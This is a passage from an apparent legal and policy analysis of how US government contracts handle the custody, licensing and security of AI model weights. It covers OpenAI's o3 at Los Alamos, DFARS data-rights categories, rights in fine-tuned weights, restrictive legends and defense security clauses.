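A claim for money would be even harder for OpenAI to bring. The Contract Disputes Act lets contractors bring claims, and Carahsoft holds the schedule contract, so the agency could object that OpenAI has no right to bring its own claim.

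#### Two limits on what the customer could owe

The agreement limits liability in two ways, which apply differently to model extraction. The first limit excludes indirect damages, including lost profits, unless the customer breaks the restrictions on use. OpenAI could therefore in principle recover the profits it lost because an agency extracted its model.

The second limit is the twelve-month cap on total liability. In this version, the cap counts only money paid to OpenAI, and the only exception is for "gross negligence or willful misconduct". A careless agency could therefore be liable for lost profits, but the cap could reduce what it owed to a trivial sum, or perhaps to nothing on a literal reading, because a OneGov customer pays Carahsoft rather than OpenAI. The cap would not protect an agency that deliberately extracted the model. If a single employee did so against orders, the two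 sides would presumably argue over whether the misconduct was the agency's.

#### Confidentiality

The confidentiality clause protects information that one party discloses to the other. It gives little protection to weights that stay on OpenAI's servers, because they are never disclosed to the agency. If OpenAI placed a copy on a government system, the agency would have to take "reasonable measures" to protect the weights. It could share them only with staff and contractors who needed them and were bound by similar duties, and it would be responsible for breaches by those people.

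"Reasonable measures" is a low and vague standard for protecting something as valuable as model weights. The agreement does not set a technical standard for the agency's systems or give OpenAI a right to inspect them. These omissions are unsurprising in a contract for a hosted service, but a developer would need much stronger protections before installing its weights at a government site.

#### What OpenAI promises to secure

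OpenAI promises each customer that it will maintain a security programme designed to protect "the Services and Customer Content" against "accidental or unlawful loss, access, or disclosure". This promise may cover model weights, because the definition of "Services" includes OpenAI's associated software and a model is arguably part of that software.

OpenAI promises to run a security programme, with measures such as multi-factor login for employees, restricted access and activity logs. Theft of the weights would not break that promise if the programme was well run. OpenAI also declines to promise that use of the service will be "uninterrupted, error free, or secure".

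An agency would struggle to enforce the promise even after a clear breach. If thieves took the weights but not the agency's data, the agency could keep using ChatGPT and would have little loss to claim. The people most exposed to a stolen model, such as the targets of someone who misuses it, cannot sue under the agreement because it excludes third-party rights.

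## Where the weights sit and who controls them

The vendor terms attached to a ChatGPT order suit a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. Some government work requires a copy of the weights elsewhere, and the developer has less control over them with each step away from its own machines. The table shows what usually applies in four arrangements, though a contract can change the details.

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who can cut off access | Main contract |
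|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | The developer's staff, and any cloud company it rents from | The developer | Vendor terms and the agency's order |
| An accredited cloud company hosts it | The cloud company's administrators and the developer's staff | The cloud company, and the developer if it runs part of the service | The developer's contract with the cloud company |
| The weights are at a government-run site | The site's administrators | The agency or the site's operator | The developer's agreement with the agency or operator |
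| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone | Nobody | A public licence |

### The developer hosts the model

An agency that uses a model through the developer's own service receives only the model's answers, so its staff cannot copy the weights in normal use. Some of the developer's engineers can copy them, and if the developer rents machines from a cloud company, that company's employees could too. The agency has no contract with the cloud company about the weights.

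The developer can also switch off a hosted model for every customer at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

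An agency that depends on a hosted model therefore risks losing it for reasons unrelated to its own contract. The developer's contractual right to cut off a particular agency is more limited. OpenAI's older federal terms, for instance, require the company to keep working during a formal dispute, though they would not physically prevent a shutdown.

### An accredited cloud company hosts it for the agency

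Accreditation means the government has approved a company's systems for data of a given sensitivity. According to TechSpot, the Pentagon can deploy AI on secure clouds it already uses, without building new infrastructure. New companies are entering the secure cloud business. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for highly classified work.

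The host's administrators control the machines, so they could in principle copy the weights. A developer can encrypt the stored files and keep the key, but the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption makes copying harder without ruling it out.

A duty to protect the weights belongs most naturally in the contract between the developer and the host, because the agency's contract with the host mainly protects government data. If the developer also has a direct agreement with the agency, as OpenAI does with the Defense Department, three contracts may cover the weights. The developer would then need to check that all three make the same party responsible for the weights.

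#### OpenAI's published deployment terms

OpenAI has published more about its classified deployment than any other developer has about its own. In a post of February 28, 2026, updated on March 2, OpenAI says that the deployment is cloud-only and that the company has full discretion over the "safety stack", the software around the model that enforces its limits. The stack includes classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests or answers, and OpenAI can update them. The company also says it is not providing models without safety training.

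If every request has to pass through OpenAI's classifiers, the company could in practice cut off access by stopping them. It would probably need cleared staff inside the network, and OpenAI promises cleared engineers and safety researchers in the post. But the post does not describe the classifiers as a way to cut off access, and someone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without them.

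OpenAI also says that it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, "as with any contract". Not all federal agreements allow this, and under DARPA's template, for example, the company can only request termination. A valid termination would end the government's permission to use the model, but it would not remove any files from the servers, and OpenAI does not say who would delete them.

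The March update adds that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the services, and that serving those agencies would require a new agreement. This limits who may use the model but does not restrict where the host may store the weights.

Press accounts add little about custody. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reported that OpenAI would place engineers with government staff to ensure "model security". The phrase more likely means keeping the model's behaviour within limits than protecting the weight files, because the article uses it while discussing behavioural safeguards.

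#### Anthropic's statement that it does not share weights

Soon after the July 2025 awards, an Anthropic official wrote, "On model weights, we do not share our model weights," in an email quoted in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's requests for information about their partnerships with the department.

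The Anthropic official also said that the company would keep working with its commercial cloud partners to meet the department's rules on handling information. If a partner's machines run Claude, they must hold a copy of the weights in some form. The statement therefore probably means that Anthropic does not give weights to its customers, including the government. The statement leaves out which cloud companies have custody of the weights and whether the promise is in any contract.

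The statement is compatible with Anthropic's later court filing about having no "kill switch", because a sealed-off commercial cloud can keep a developer from seeing its model without giving the customer the files. Events in 2026 fit the filing. The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike in Iran. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the defense secretary banned it.

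Removing a model from a classified network can take time even when the customer's leadership wants it gone. According to TechSpot, Claude reached such networks largely through Palantir's Maven platform, so Anthropic's contract with Palantir may contain more terms on ending that access than its agreement with the department.

### The weights are installed at a government-run site

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the office that made the 2025 awards. He told DefenseScoop he wanted to know whether the companies had supplied their raw weights. He said it was "a big deal" if they had, because the government "can do a lot more than just getting access to the model itself".

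The article does not list what he had in mind, but the technical possibilities are well known. With the files, an agency could run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it on agency data, study its internal workings, or keep using it after the contract ended. A contract can forbid all of these, but the agency's own staff would have to enforce the ban at any site the developer cannot see.

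Retraining at the site also puts the government's own secrets in the weights. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that if the military fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on critical data, outsiders may be able to extract that data from the model's answers alone. The developer would then own the original weights, but the government would have good reason never to give it the modified version.

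Many classified sites are "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks. An air gap blocks ordinary remote theft, but not theft by a dishonest employee or someone who gets in by another route. Recent evidence also suggests that classified systems have weaknesses. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit a flaw as quickly as it found it.

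A break-in at a site shared by a national laboratory and a frontier AI developer could hurt both parties. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets at such a site could also learn about nuclear-related work. The government therefore has its own reason to guard the weights, even if no contract requires it to.

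#### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI has placed weights at a government site at least once. In May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The model, then one of the company's most advanced, was to be installed on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, does nuclear weapons research for the Energy Department.

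The official pages confirm the installation, but none mentions the weights or how they arrived, so they don't confirm the briefcases. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to "install" OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado. In a release that August, the laboratory reported that Venado was running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration's version of that release, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), says only that Venado was running OpenAI's "o-series" models.

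Whether or not the story of the briefcases is accurate, the government laboratory must have received a copy of the weights. It says that the model runs on Venado's own chips, and a model cannot run without its weights. Vox reports that the laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet, so Venado could not be passing questions to OpenAI's servers.

Vox says Venado joined a classified network in August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated May 15, describes the move as already under way, and the August release says it happened "earlier this year". Vox may have confused the announcement with the move, or the move may have taken months. The date matters for custody because, if the weights arrived before Venado moved, they spent some time on a less restricted network, where different people may have had access.

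##### Which contract covered it

An earlier agreement probably governed the reported delivery to Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that agreement on the same January day as the laboratory's partnership. OpenAI's $200 million defense agreement almost certainly did not govern the delivery, because the Defense Department signed it afterward, in June 2025, and Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department.

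OpenAI says it signed with "the U.S. National Laboratories", a collective name for 17 institutions. A private company, Triad National Security, LLC, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's counterparty could be Triad, the department or several laboratory operators together. There may also be a separate, more detailed contract for the installation.

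Who signed the contract affects whom OpenAI could pursue if someone copied the weights. If Triad signed for itself, the contract would be between two private companies, so OpenAI would ordinarily have to claim against Triad and might have no direct contract claim against the government, which owns the work. If the Energy Department signed, OpenAI's claim would be against the United States, under whatever dispute procedure the contract or federal law provides.

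Microsoft's part is also unclear. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for AI computing and wrote that it would "work with Microsoft" on the deployment, which could mean anything from technical help to a formal role in the contract. Venado is the laboratory's machine, so Microsoft did not need custody of the weights for the model to run there.

##### What the laboratory's users can reach

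Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share Venado. Vox reports that they use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT, so most of them need access to the model but not to its weights. A custody clause would have to control the conduct of the much smaller group of administrators who run the machine.

OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations from researchers with security clearances. This gives the company some influence over how the laboratories use the model, but a review of proposed uses would not reveal that an administrator had copied the weights.

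There is no public information on how many copies of the weights Los Alamos holds, including backups, or on what happened to the briefcases. It is also not public whether OpenAI has since replaced o3 with a newer model or, if so, who had to erase the old weights. The laboratory planned two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for 2026. An agreement that names only Venado might not allow the laboratory to copy the weights to them, but one that refers to the laboratory's systems in general probably would.

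OpenAI has no general rule against government custody of model weights, since it has already let weights go to Los Alamos, a site it does not run. The "cloud-only" description applies to its agreement with the Defense Department.

### The developer publishes the weights

When a developer publishes weights, anyone can download and copy them, including the agency, its contractors and foreign governments. The developer can stop offering downloads and updates, but it cannot recall existing copies. A public licence sets the conditions of use, and an agency may also sign a contract for support or hosting.

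Among the companies that signed the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, Nvidia is the clear example of a developer that publishes model weights, with its open Nemotron models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued on grounds of transparency that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot. Published weights also protect an agency from a sudden loss of service, because the developer cannot disable a copy the agency runs itself. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June 2026, an agency running its own copy of Nemotron would have been unaffected.

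The startup Reflection plans to make open models, but according to TechSpot it had not yet released one when the Pentagon signed the agreement. Until a developer publishes a model, its weights are as secret as those of a closed model. If Reflection gave the department an early copy, it would need the same custody terms as OpenAI or Google, because it could lose the advantage of launching first if someone stole the weights before release.

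Custody also matters after publication. The agency has to be able to check its files against the published originals to detect tampering. If it retrains the model on classified data, the government would have custody of secret weights that the original developer would have little stake in protecting.

### What a custody clause would need to state

The three laboratories that share Venado have already written rules for moving weights among themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia jointly trained a prototype model under a single memorandum of understanding, which set out procedures for transferring weights and managing data. Each laboratory trained on its own data without sharing it, and software then sent the updated weights between them to be averaged into one model before the next round.

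The memorandum is a useful precedent, but it covered a simpler case because the three laboratories all work for the NNSA and were building the model for themselves. A clause for a commercial model has to protect an owner who will not be present and whose competitors would value the weights.

Such a clause would first need to name the site, the system and the company or office that administers it. "A classified network" is too vague, because a network can include machines run by different organisations. The clause should also cover changes to a named system. Venado moved to a classified network in the same year that OpenAI's model arrived, so OpenAI could have learned little about who could reach the weights from Venado's physical address alone. Advance notice of such a move would give the developer time to object.

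The clause should carefully define which copies are permitted. A ban on all copying would be unworkable because a computer copies weights into memory whenever it runs the model, and a large system such as Venado, which has 2,560 of its main type of chip, may spread or repeat them across many chips. The clause could allow temporary copies in memory and limit the number of stored copies, including backups. It should also state whether a retrained version counts as a copy, because the agency could otherwise treat it as a new file outside the limit. The government's rights in that version are a matter for the licence. The clause could also require a distinct mark on each stored copy to help trace a leak.

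The handover terms should identify when responsibility passes. In a delivery like the one Vox describes, responsibility could pass when a named official signs for the storage devices, or later, when the laboratory confirms that the installed files match the originals. The choice would determine who is responsible for a theft in transit or during installation. A second handover can occur without the weights moving, if the government replaces the company that runs the site. The clause should require the new operator to accept the old one's duties before it takes control.

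Returning weights is less useful than returning equipment, because the developer still has its own copy and the site may have kept another. The more important duty is to destroy every stored copy, including backups, when the agreement ends or a newer model replaces the old one. A developer would want a deadline, a signed certificate, and preferably one of its own cleared employees as a witness. The government may refuse to let storage devices leave a classified system, so the clause should allow destruction on site. The contract should cover versions retrained on secret data separately, because the government may want to keep them. Unless the contract requires their destruction, the government could keep running a model built on the developer's weights after the rest of the agreement ends.

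## What rights the government acquires in the weights

A custody clause determines who guards a copy of the weights, but the government also needs a licence to run, change or pass on that copy. Federal contracts grant this licence as "data rights". The Defense Department (DoD) defines data rights in its *IP Strategy Brochure* as the licence rights it acquires in technical data and computer software. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that the government rarely takes ownership of a contractor's intellectual property. A developer therefore normally keeps title to its weights, however broad the government's licence is.

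The government's data rights determine whether it breaches the contract by disclosing the weights. Suppose an Army office gives its copy of a developer's weights to a rival AI company that is building a tool for the Army. Under a narrow licence, the office has broken the contract. Under a licence for all government purposes, the contract allows the disclosure, even though a competitor now has the developer's main product. Under the broadest rights, the office could post the weights online without breaching the licence, although secrecy or export laws might still forbid it. No licence permits theft by an outsider, so the agency's responsibility for a theft depends on its security duties.

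DoD's *Intellectual Property Guidebook* (2025) warns staff that rights earned by paying for development are "useless without delivery". Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* describes a newer DoD manual that separates delivery, which puts data in government custody, from access, which lets officials reach data remotely in a repository the contractor controls. A developer could use that distinction to let officials examine its weights without giving up custody.

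Even a promise to deliver the weights may be hard to enforce. According to DoD's guidebook, the Court of Federal Claims has never ordered a contractor to hand over technical data or software under a defense contract. A developer that broke such a promise could face contract termination or a claim for money, but probably not an order to hand over the weights.

### The defense categories

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's addition to the FAR, sets the data rights in ordinary defense contracts. The government's rights in noncommercial software depend mainly on who paid to develop it.

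| Category | What triggers it | What the agency may do with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development, or the developer left off the restrictive legend | Use, change and disclose them for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the developer shared the cost | Use them, and give them to other contractors for government work but not commercial work; after five years, normally, the rights become unlimited |
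| Restricted rights | The developer paid for all the development | Run and modify them within tight limits, and disclose them to a few support contractors for specific tasks |
| Commercial licence | The weights are part of a commercial product | Whatever the developer's usual licence allows, if it is consistent with federal law |

Only money that a contractor charges directly to a FAR contract necessarily counts as government funding. A developer can recover some of its own research costs through overhead and still treat the result as privately funded.

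The five-year period of government purpose rights would end late in the commercial life of most models. Few customers would now pay for a model trained in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. But the developer would have little protection while the weights were worth most, because any federal agency could give them to any of its contractors for government work.

Restricted rights fit AI models badly. The standard definition lets the agency use the software on only one computer at a time unless the contract allows more, while a frontier model may run across many chips and serve thousands of users. The agency may modify the software, which arguably lets its own staff retrain the weights, but the same limits on use and disclosure apply to the modified version.

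The commercial category probably covers standard products such as ChatGPT Enterprise. The funding test does not apply to commercial software, and the government normally accepts the licence that the seller offers the public. GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 contains its own licence for civilian purchases. However, a developer that keeps its weights secret sells the public a service, not copies of the weights, so it may have no customary licence for a copy on a government machine. The two sides would then need to write one.

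#### Are weights software?

The DFARS definition of computer software covers programs, source code and related material that would let someone recreate the software, but not databases. Weights are numbers that a program reads, not instructions, so a government lawyer could argue that they are technical data. A developer could reply that they are part of the software because the program does nothing useful without them.

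Whether weights are technical data or computer software could matter more than who paid to develop them. For noncommercial products, DoD may require unlimited rights in technical data necessary for operation or maintenance, even if the developer paid for everything. Weights could fall under this rule because an agency cannot operate a model without them, though the developer would presumably invoke the exception for detailed manufacturing or process data. No court appears to have decided the question for model weights, but a contract can avoid it by defining them as computer software.

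### Negotiated terms in prototype agreements

None of these categories applies automatically to a prototype agreement. Even if the government pays for all the work, it gets only the rights the agreement grants. DoD's guidebook compares negotiating these rights to negotiating a special licence. Copyright, patent and trade secret laws still apply.

The developer also loses a protection under a prototype agreement. In an ordinary contract, DoD may ask for more than the standard rights but cannot make the additional rights a condition of award. The procurement laws on data rights don't govern prototype agreements, so an agency can demand much more at the outset. DARPA's template, for example, includes unlimited rights that continue even if DARPA ends the project early.

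DoD advises its negotiators not to reuse DFARS terms with altered meanings, because officials may later confuse the two versions. DARPA's template nonetheless defines "government purpose rights" without the DFARS five-year limit. An official who found that label on an old weights file might wrongly assume the rights had become unlimited and release the weights.

Under the DFARS funding test, money spent through a prototype agreement does not count as government funding. If DoD pays to fine-tune a model under a prototype agreement with no data-rights terms, then buys the model under an ordinary production contract, the developer could claim that the model was privately funded and offer only restricted rights. The 2025 agreements could lead to production contracts, so the government has good reason to settle its rights in any retrained weights beforehand.

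### Who could use or disclose fine-tuned weights

Suppose a developer spends $300 million of its own money training a base model. A defense office then pays it $2 million to fine-tune the model on aircraft maintenance records. If fine-tuning changes one weight from 0.500 to 0.503, the difference is 0.003. Repeating the subtraction for every weight produces a file of differences, and anyone with two of the three files can calculate the other:

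base weights + differences = fine-tuned weights

The table assumes that the model is not a commercial product and that the government paid for all the fine-tuning.

| File | Rights under an ordinary defense contract | Rights under DARPA's template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Restricted | Unlimited if the company delivers them under the reporting requirements; otherwise probably none |
| Differences | Probably unlimited | Unlimited |
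| Fine-tuned weights | Unclear | Probably unlimited |

Under DFARS, officials apply the funding test to the smallest part of a system that they can practicably separate. This works well for an aircraft with a privately funded radar, and it also works for a model if the developer fine-tunes it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights stored apart from the base. The agency could then have unlimited rights in the adapter and restricted rights in the base. The agency could publish the adapter, but nobody could run it without the base model.

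Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, so the finished file has no separate government-funded part. The government could argue that it paid for the new file and should have unlimited rights. The developer could answer that private money paid for nearly all of the model's ability, so the rights should stay restricted. Mixed funding normally leads to government purpose rights. That would be the obvious compromise, but it would favor the government heavily. After paying $2 million, DoD could give other contractors a model that cost $302 million to make, provided they used it for government work.

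DoD's guidebook addresses this problem in general terms by recommending that privately funded components be kept separate from the rest of a system, partly so that one side does not gain the benefits of the other's much larger investment by making a minimal one. That principle favours adapters, but it is guidance for planning a purchase and would not bind a court.

If the government may disclose both the fine-tuned weights and their differences from the base weights, anyone who receives them can subtract the differences from the fine-tuned weights and recover the base weights. The restriction on the base file would then be nearly worthless. A developer would therefore want the contract to restrict disclosure of any combination of files from which someone could reconstruct the base weights.

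The developer might avoid the funding test by arguing that the fine-tuned model is still a commercial product. Under DFARS, commercial software can remain commercial after minor modification for the government. Fine-tuning on a few thousand maintenance records might count as minor, but months of retraining for a military mission probably would not. If the argument succeeded, the government would have only the commercial licence, even though it had paid for the fine-tuning.

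Even a developer that holds title may be unable to use a model retrained on classified records, because the government may refuse to release it. An article in the National Law Review lists ownership of fine-tuned weights among the key questions in defense AI contracts. The parties would be unwise to leave ownership to the default rules.

### Restrictive legends and the cost of omitting one

A developer can lose its protection through a clerical mistake. Before award of an ordinary defense contract, it must normally list the data and software it will deliver with restrictions, and it must then put the prescribed legend on each restricted item at delivery. DoD may postpone reviewing these claims until after award, and it must respect a claimed restriction during a dispute, even if the restriction later proves unjustified.

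If the developer omits the restrictive legend, DFARS presumes that the government has unlimited rights. The developer normally has six months to ask permission to add the legend at its own expense. It must show that the omission was accidental and that the restriction is justified, and it must release the government from liability for disclosures made in the meantime.

Suppose an engineer delivers restricted weights on an unmarked drive, and the agency gives copies to three contractors. Two months later the developer notices the missing legend and gets permission to add it. The correction protects the weights from then on, but the developer has no claim against the government for the earlier disclosures and would have to ask for the copies back.

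A sensible developer would put the legend on the storage device that holds the weights, in the delivery letter and in the file's metadata (descriptive text stored with the weights). Converting the file to another format can remove the metadata, so the contract should require the agency to add the legend again to each converted copy.

*Boeing v. Secretary of the Air Force*, which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in December 2020, concerned an unauthorised legend. Boeing had delivered technical data under two contracts for F-15 fighter work, and the Air Force had unlimited rights in it. Boeing marked the data with a notice that people outside the government could use it only with permission from Boeing or the government. The Air Force rejected the notice because it was not one of the legends the contracts allowed, and the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals sided with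 the Air Force.

The appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the marking rules covered only legends that restrict the government's rights, so they did not prohibit a notice aimed solely at outsiders. The two sides still disagreed about whether Boeing's notice also restricted the government, and the court sent that question back to the board.

A developer could therefore mark its weights as proprietary even if the government has unlimited rights in them. The notice would help the developer show that anyone who copied the weights without permission knew who owned them. The government could still permit others to copy them. The ruling does not help a developer that forgot to mark restricted weights.

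The decision interprets a DFARS clause, so it does not directly govern a prototype agreement with its own marking rules. DARPA's template prescribes a single legend that refers the reader to the agreement for any restrictions, so a contractor who found the legend on a weights file would need the agreement to know whether there were any. The data article has no procedure for adding a missing legend, so a developer would have to negotiate such a procedure.

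### Why the government wants broad rights and developers resist

Much of the government's interest in data rights comes from decades of trouble maintaining weapons. The lawyer Roland Trope cites a 2006 GAO report in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article for the American Bar Association. The Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to maintain the C-17 transport aircraft, but it lacked the necessary data rights and some suppliers refused to provide the data. In a later review, GAO found that gaps in data rights had left some defense programmes dependent on a single supplier.

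According to Trope, DoD guidance from 2001 advised officials to acquire only the rights they absolutely needed. The guidebook that replaced it in 2025 advises them to plan for a system's whole working life. The law-firm alert *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* notes that the guidebook creates no new law.

#### The August 2025 supplement

In August 2025, DoD published a supplement to the guidebook on AI programmes. Its list of possible objectives includes maintaining AI systems without depending on the contractor, retraining models on new data, letting the government or its partners modify a system, and moving it to other platforms. If a programme plans to retrain or move a model, officials should work out in advance how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation.

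Trope counts nine references to retraining and considers it a particular priority for the department. Unlike an aircraft, which stays much the same after delivery, a model may need retraining because it loses accuracy as conditions change or because the military wants it for a new mission. His main criticism is that the supplement doesn't specify who would retrain it. The developer, the government or one of the developer's competitors could do so, and each would need different rights and different access to the weights.

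The supplement classifies weights as "model data" and says that this data determines the ability to retrain a model and change its behaviour. Trope infers that DoD may want enough control to escape limits on use that a developer has negotiated. His inference is plausible, but the passage describes what weights make possible and does not claim a right to them. The same list of objectives includes safeguarding intellectual property in privately developed technology. The supplement also says that an agency may buy AI as a service, in which case it might never receive the weights.

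Trope calls DoD's strategy "conflicted" because the department told its staff in the supplement to explain to vendors why the government needed particular rights, then within about six months threatened Anthropic with punitive measures in a dispute over the permitted uses of Claude. Trope expects other developers to become more cautious about defense work.

The Anthropic dispute was about how the military could use the model. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in the department's AI service contracts within 180 days. That language concerns what the military may use a model for, and would not by itself entitle an agency to receive the weights or give them to another contractor.

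#### The developers' objections

A developer's most obvious reason to refuse broad rights is that the weights are its product. Trope describes how AI companies keep their models as a "black box" that customers cannot open. A government purpose licence would let competitors study the weights while working for the government. Even if they obeyed the ban on commercial use, the developer would struggle to verify that they had learned nothing for their own models.

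Control over the model's behaviour is another reason. A model retrained by the government or a contractor might act in ways the developer had not tested, or do work the developer had ruled out. Trope compares the Anthropic dispute to Google's decision not to seek further work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after thousands of employees objected.

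Some government publications accept part of the commercial objection. DoD's guidebook warns that reducing a company's return on private investment may discourage it from working with the department. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes the standard government purpose licence as almost certainly far broader than a particular system needs, and possibly too expensive to buy. The training slides for a *Small Business Boot Camp* (2026) list "IP overreach" as a problem, including demands for government purpose rights in everything regardless of need.

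#### Narrower licences

DoD is therefore exploring licences negotiated for a specific use. The guidebook gives officials a template for stating what data they need, who will use it, where, and for what task. For model weights, a licence might let government staff and one named support contractor run and fine-tune the model for aircraft maintenance at a particular site until the end of 2028. Disclosing the weights to anyone else would clearly breach the licence.

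Such a licence could leave the government stranded if the developer went out of business or stopped supporting the model. DoD's guidebook suggests two tools for this risk. The government can negotiate an option to buy further rights later at an agreed price, or it can pay an independent escrow agent to hold the data and release it only under agreed conditions, such as the company's closure. Both tools come from ordinary FAR contracting, but the parties can also write them into a prototype agreement. A developer might prefer escrow to giving the government a copy immediately, but escrow would add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

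## Security clauses and whether they cover the weights

Data rights cover what an agency may do with weights it lawfully holds, while security clauses determine whether anyone must protect those weights from theft. Federal security clauses mostly require contractors to protect the government's information and place few duties on the agency. They therefore protect a developer's weights mainly when the weights are on the same machines as government information or count as government information themselves.

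| Rule | What contractors must protect | Standard | Does it cover a developer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Restricted but unclassified defense information on their own systems | NIST SP 800-171 | Usually not, unless the weights have a military use and the department restricts them |
| DFARS 252.239-7010 | Government data in a cloud service | The Defense Department's cloud security guide | Usually not, unless the government has its own copy |
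| GSAR 552.239-7001 (proposed) | Prompts, answers and models customised for the government | Mostly general safeguards | Only customised weights |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act | AI systems that the department acquires | A framework that the department must write | Yes, by name |

### The defense clause on covered information

The Defense Department puts DFARS 252.204-7012 in almost all its ordinary contracts, except those solely for off-the-shelf products. The clause requires the contractor to provide "adequate security" for its own computer systems that handle covered defense information. This information must belong to a controlled category, such as technical information with a military use that the department restricts. It must also be connected to the contract, either because the department supplied it and identified it as controlled or because the contractor developed,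 used or stored it while doing the work.

The base weights of a commercial model would usually fall outside the definition. A contractor may well use them to do the work, but a general-purpose model has no specifically military use, and the department has not restricted its distribution. Weights fine-tuned on restricted aircraft manuals are much more likely to qualify, because they have a military use, the contractor made them for the contract, and someone might be able to extract the manuals' contents from them. Whether weights are software or technical data does not matter, because the clause covers both.

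Federal rules on controlled unclassified information lead to a similar result. They exclude information that a company keeps in its own systems unless it came from an agency or was made for one, so they don't cover most commercial weights. If the developer gave an agency a copy, that copy would probably count as proprietary business information, and agency staff would have to handle it under those rules. But that duty would come from a regulation, so a developer might struggle to base a contract claim on it.

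The contractor must follow Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version the department has used for assessments has 110 requirements, on subjects such as logins, activity records and encryption. These also make weights harder to steal, but NIST wrote them for sensitive information in general, and none is specific to weights, as a limit on how much data can leave the server that runs the model would be. If the contractor stores covered information with an outside cloud company, that company's security must be equivalent to the moderate level of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services.

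Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on restricted manuals and stores the fine-tuned weights on separate servers from the base weights. The clause would apply to the servers with the fine-tuned weights, so a thief could copy the base weights from the other servers without putting the developer in breach. If the developer kept both on the same servers, the clause would also protect the base weights, although it was not written for them.

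Where the weights are stored also determines whether the department learns of a theft. A contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects a covered system or the covered information in it. The contractor would probably have to report the theft of the base weights alone from a covered system, but would not have to report their theft from a purely commercial one.

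After an incident, the contractor must keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days, and the department may ask for them. A copy of a server that runs a model could contain the weights. The government must guard against unauthorised use or release of proprietary information, such as these weights, that it obtains from a contractor under the clause. The contractor is supposed to mark such information where practicable, so a developer should mark any weights before handing over a disk copy. The government's duty does not cover weights that the developer delivered for the agency to run.

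A main contractor must include the clause in its subcontracts if the subcontractor will handle covered information, even for commercial services. An integrator that sends restricted maintenance records to a developer's model would therefore have to include the clause in its contract with the developer. These requirements do not apply automatically to a prototype agreement. DARPA's template has its own 72-hour reporting requirement, but no public information shows which security terms are in the four agreements of 2025.

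### The defense cloud clause

When the department buys cloud computing, it uses DFARS 252.239-7010. The contractor must apply the security controls that the department's cloud guide sets for the relevant impact level, and must normally keep government data in the United States. The contractor may use that data only as the contract allows and must report cyber incidents related to the service.

The clause defines government data as any information or machine-readable material that the government creates or obtains in the course of official business. If a developer runs its own model in the cloud and sells the answers, the government has not obtained the weights, so they are not government data. If an agency receives a copy of the weights and uploads it to its account with a cloud company, the government has obtained that copy, and the cloud company must protect it as government data. The clause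 therefore gives a developer's weights more protection once the agency has its own copy, although that copy is also another place from which someone could steal them.

Another category, government-related data, covers information that the contractor creates or obtains by processing government data. It excludes business records, as well as software and algorithms that the contractor does not apply uniquely to government data. The exclusion would cover a base model that serves thousands of customers, but probably not a model retrained on one agency's records for that agency alone, so the contractor would have to treat the retrained model's weights much like the agency's own data.

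The cloud company owes all these duties to the department, so a developer whose weights leaked would have to rely on its own contract with the cloud company.

### GSA's draft of March 2026

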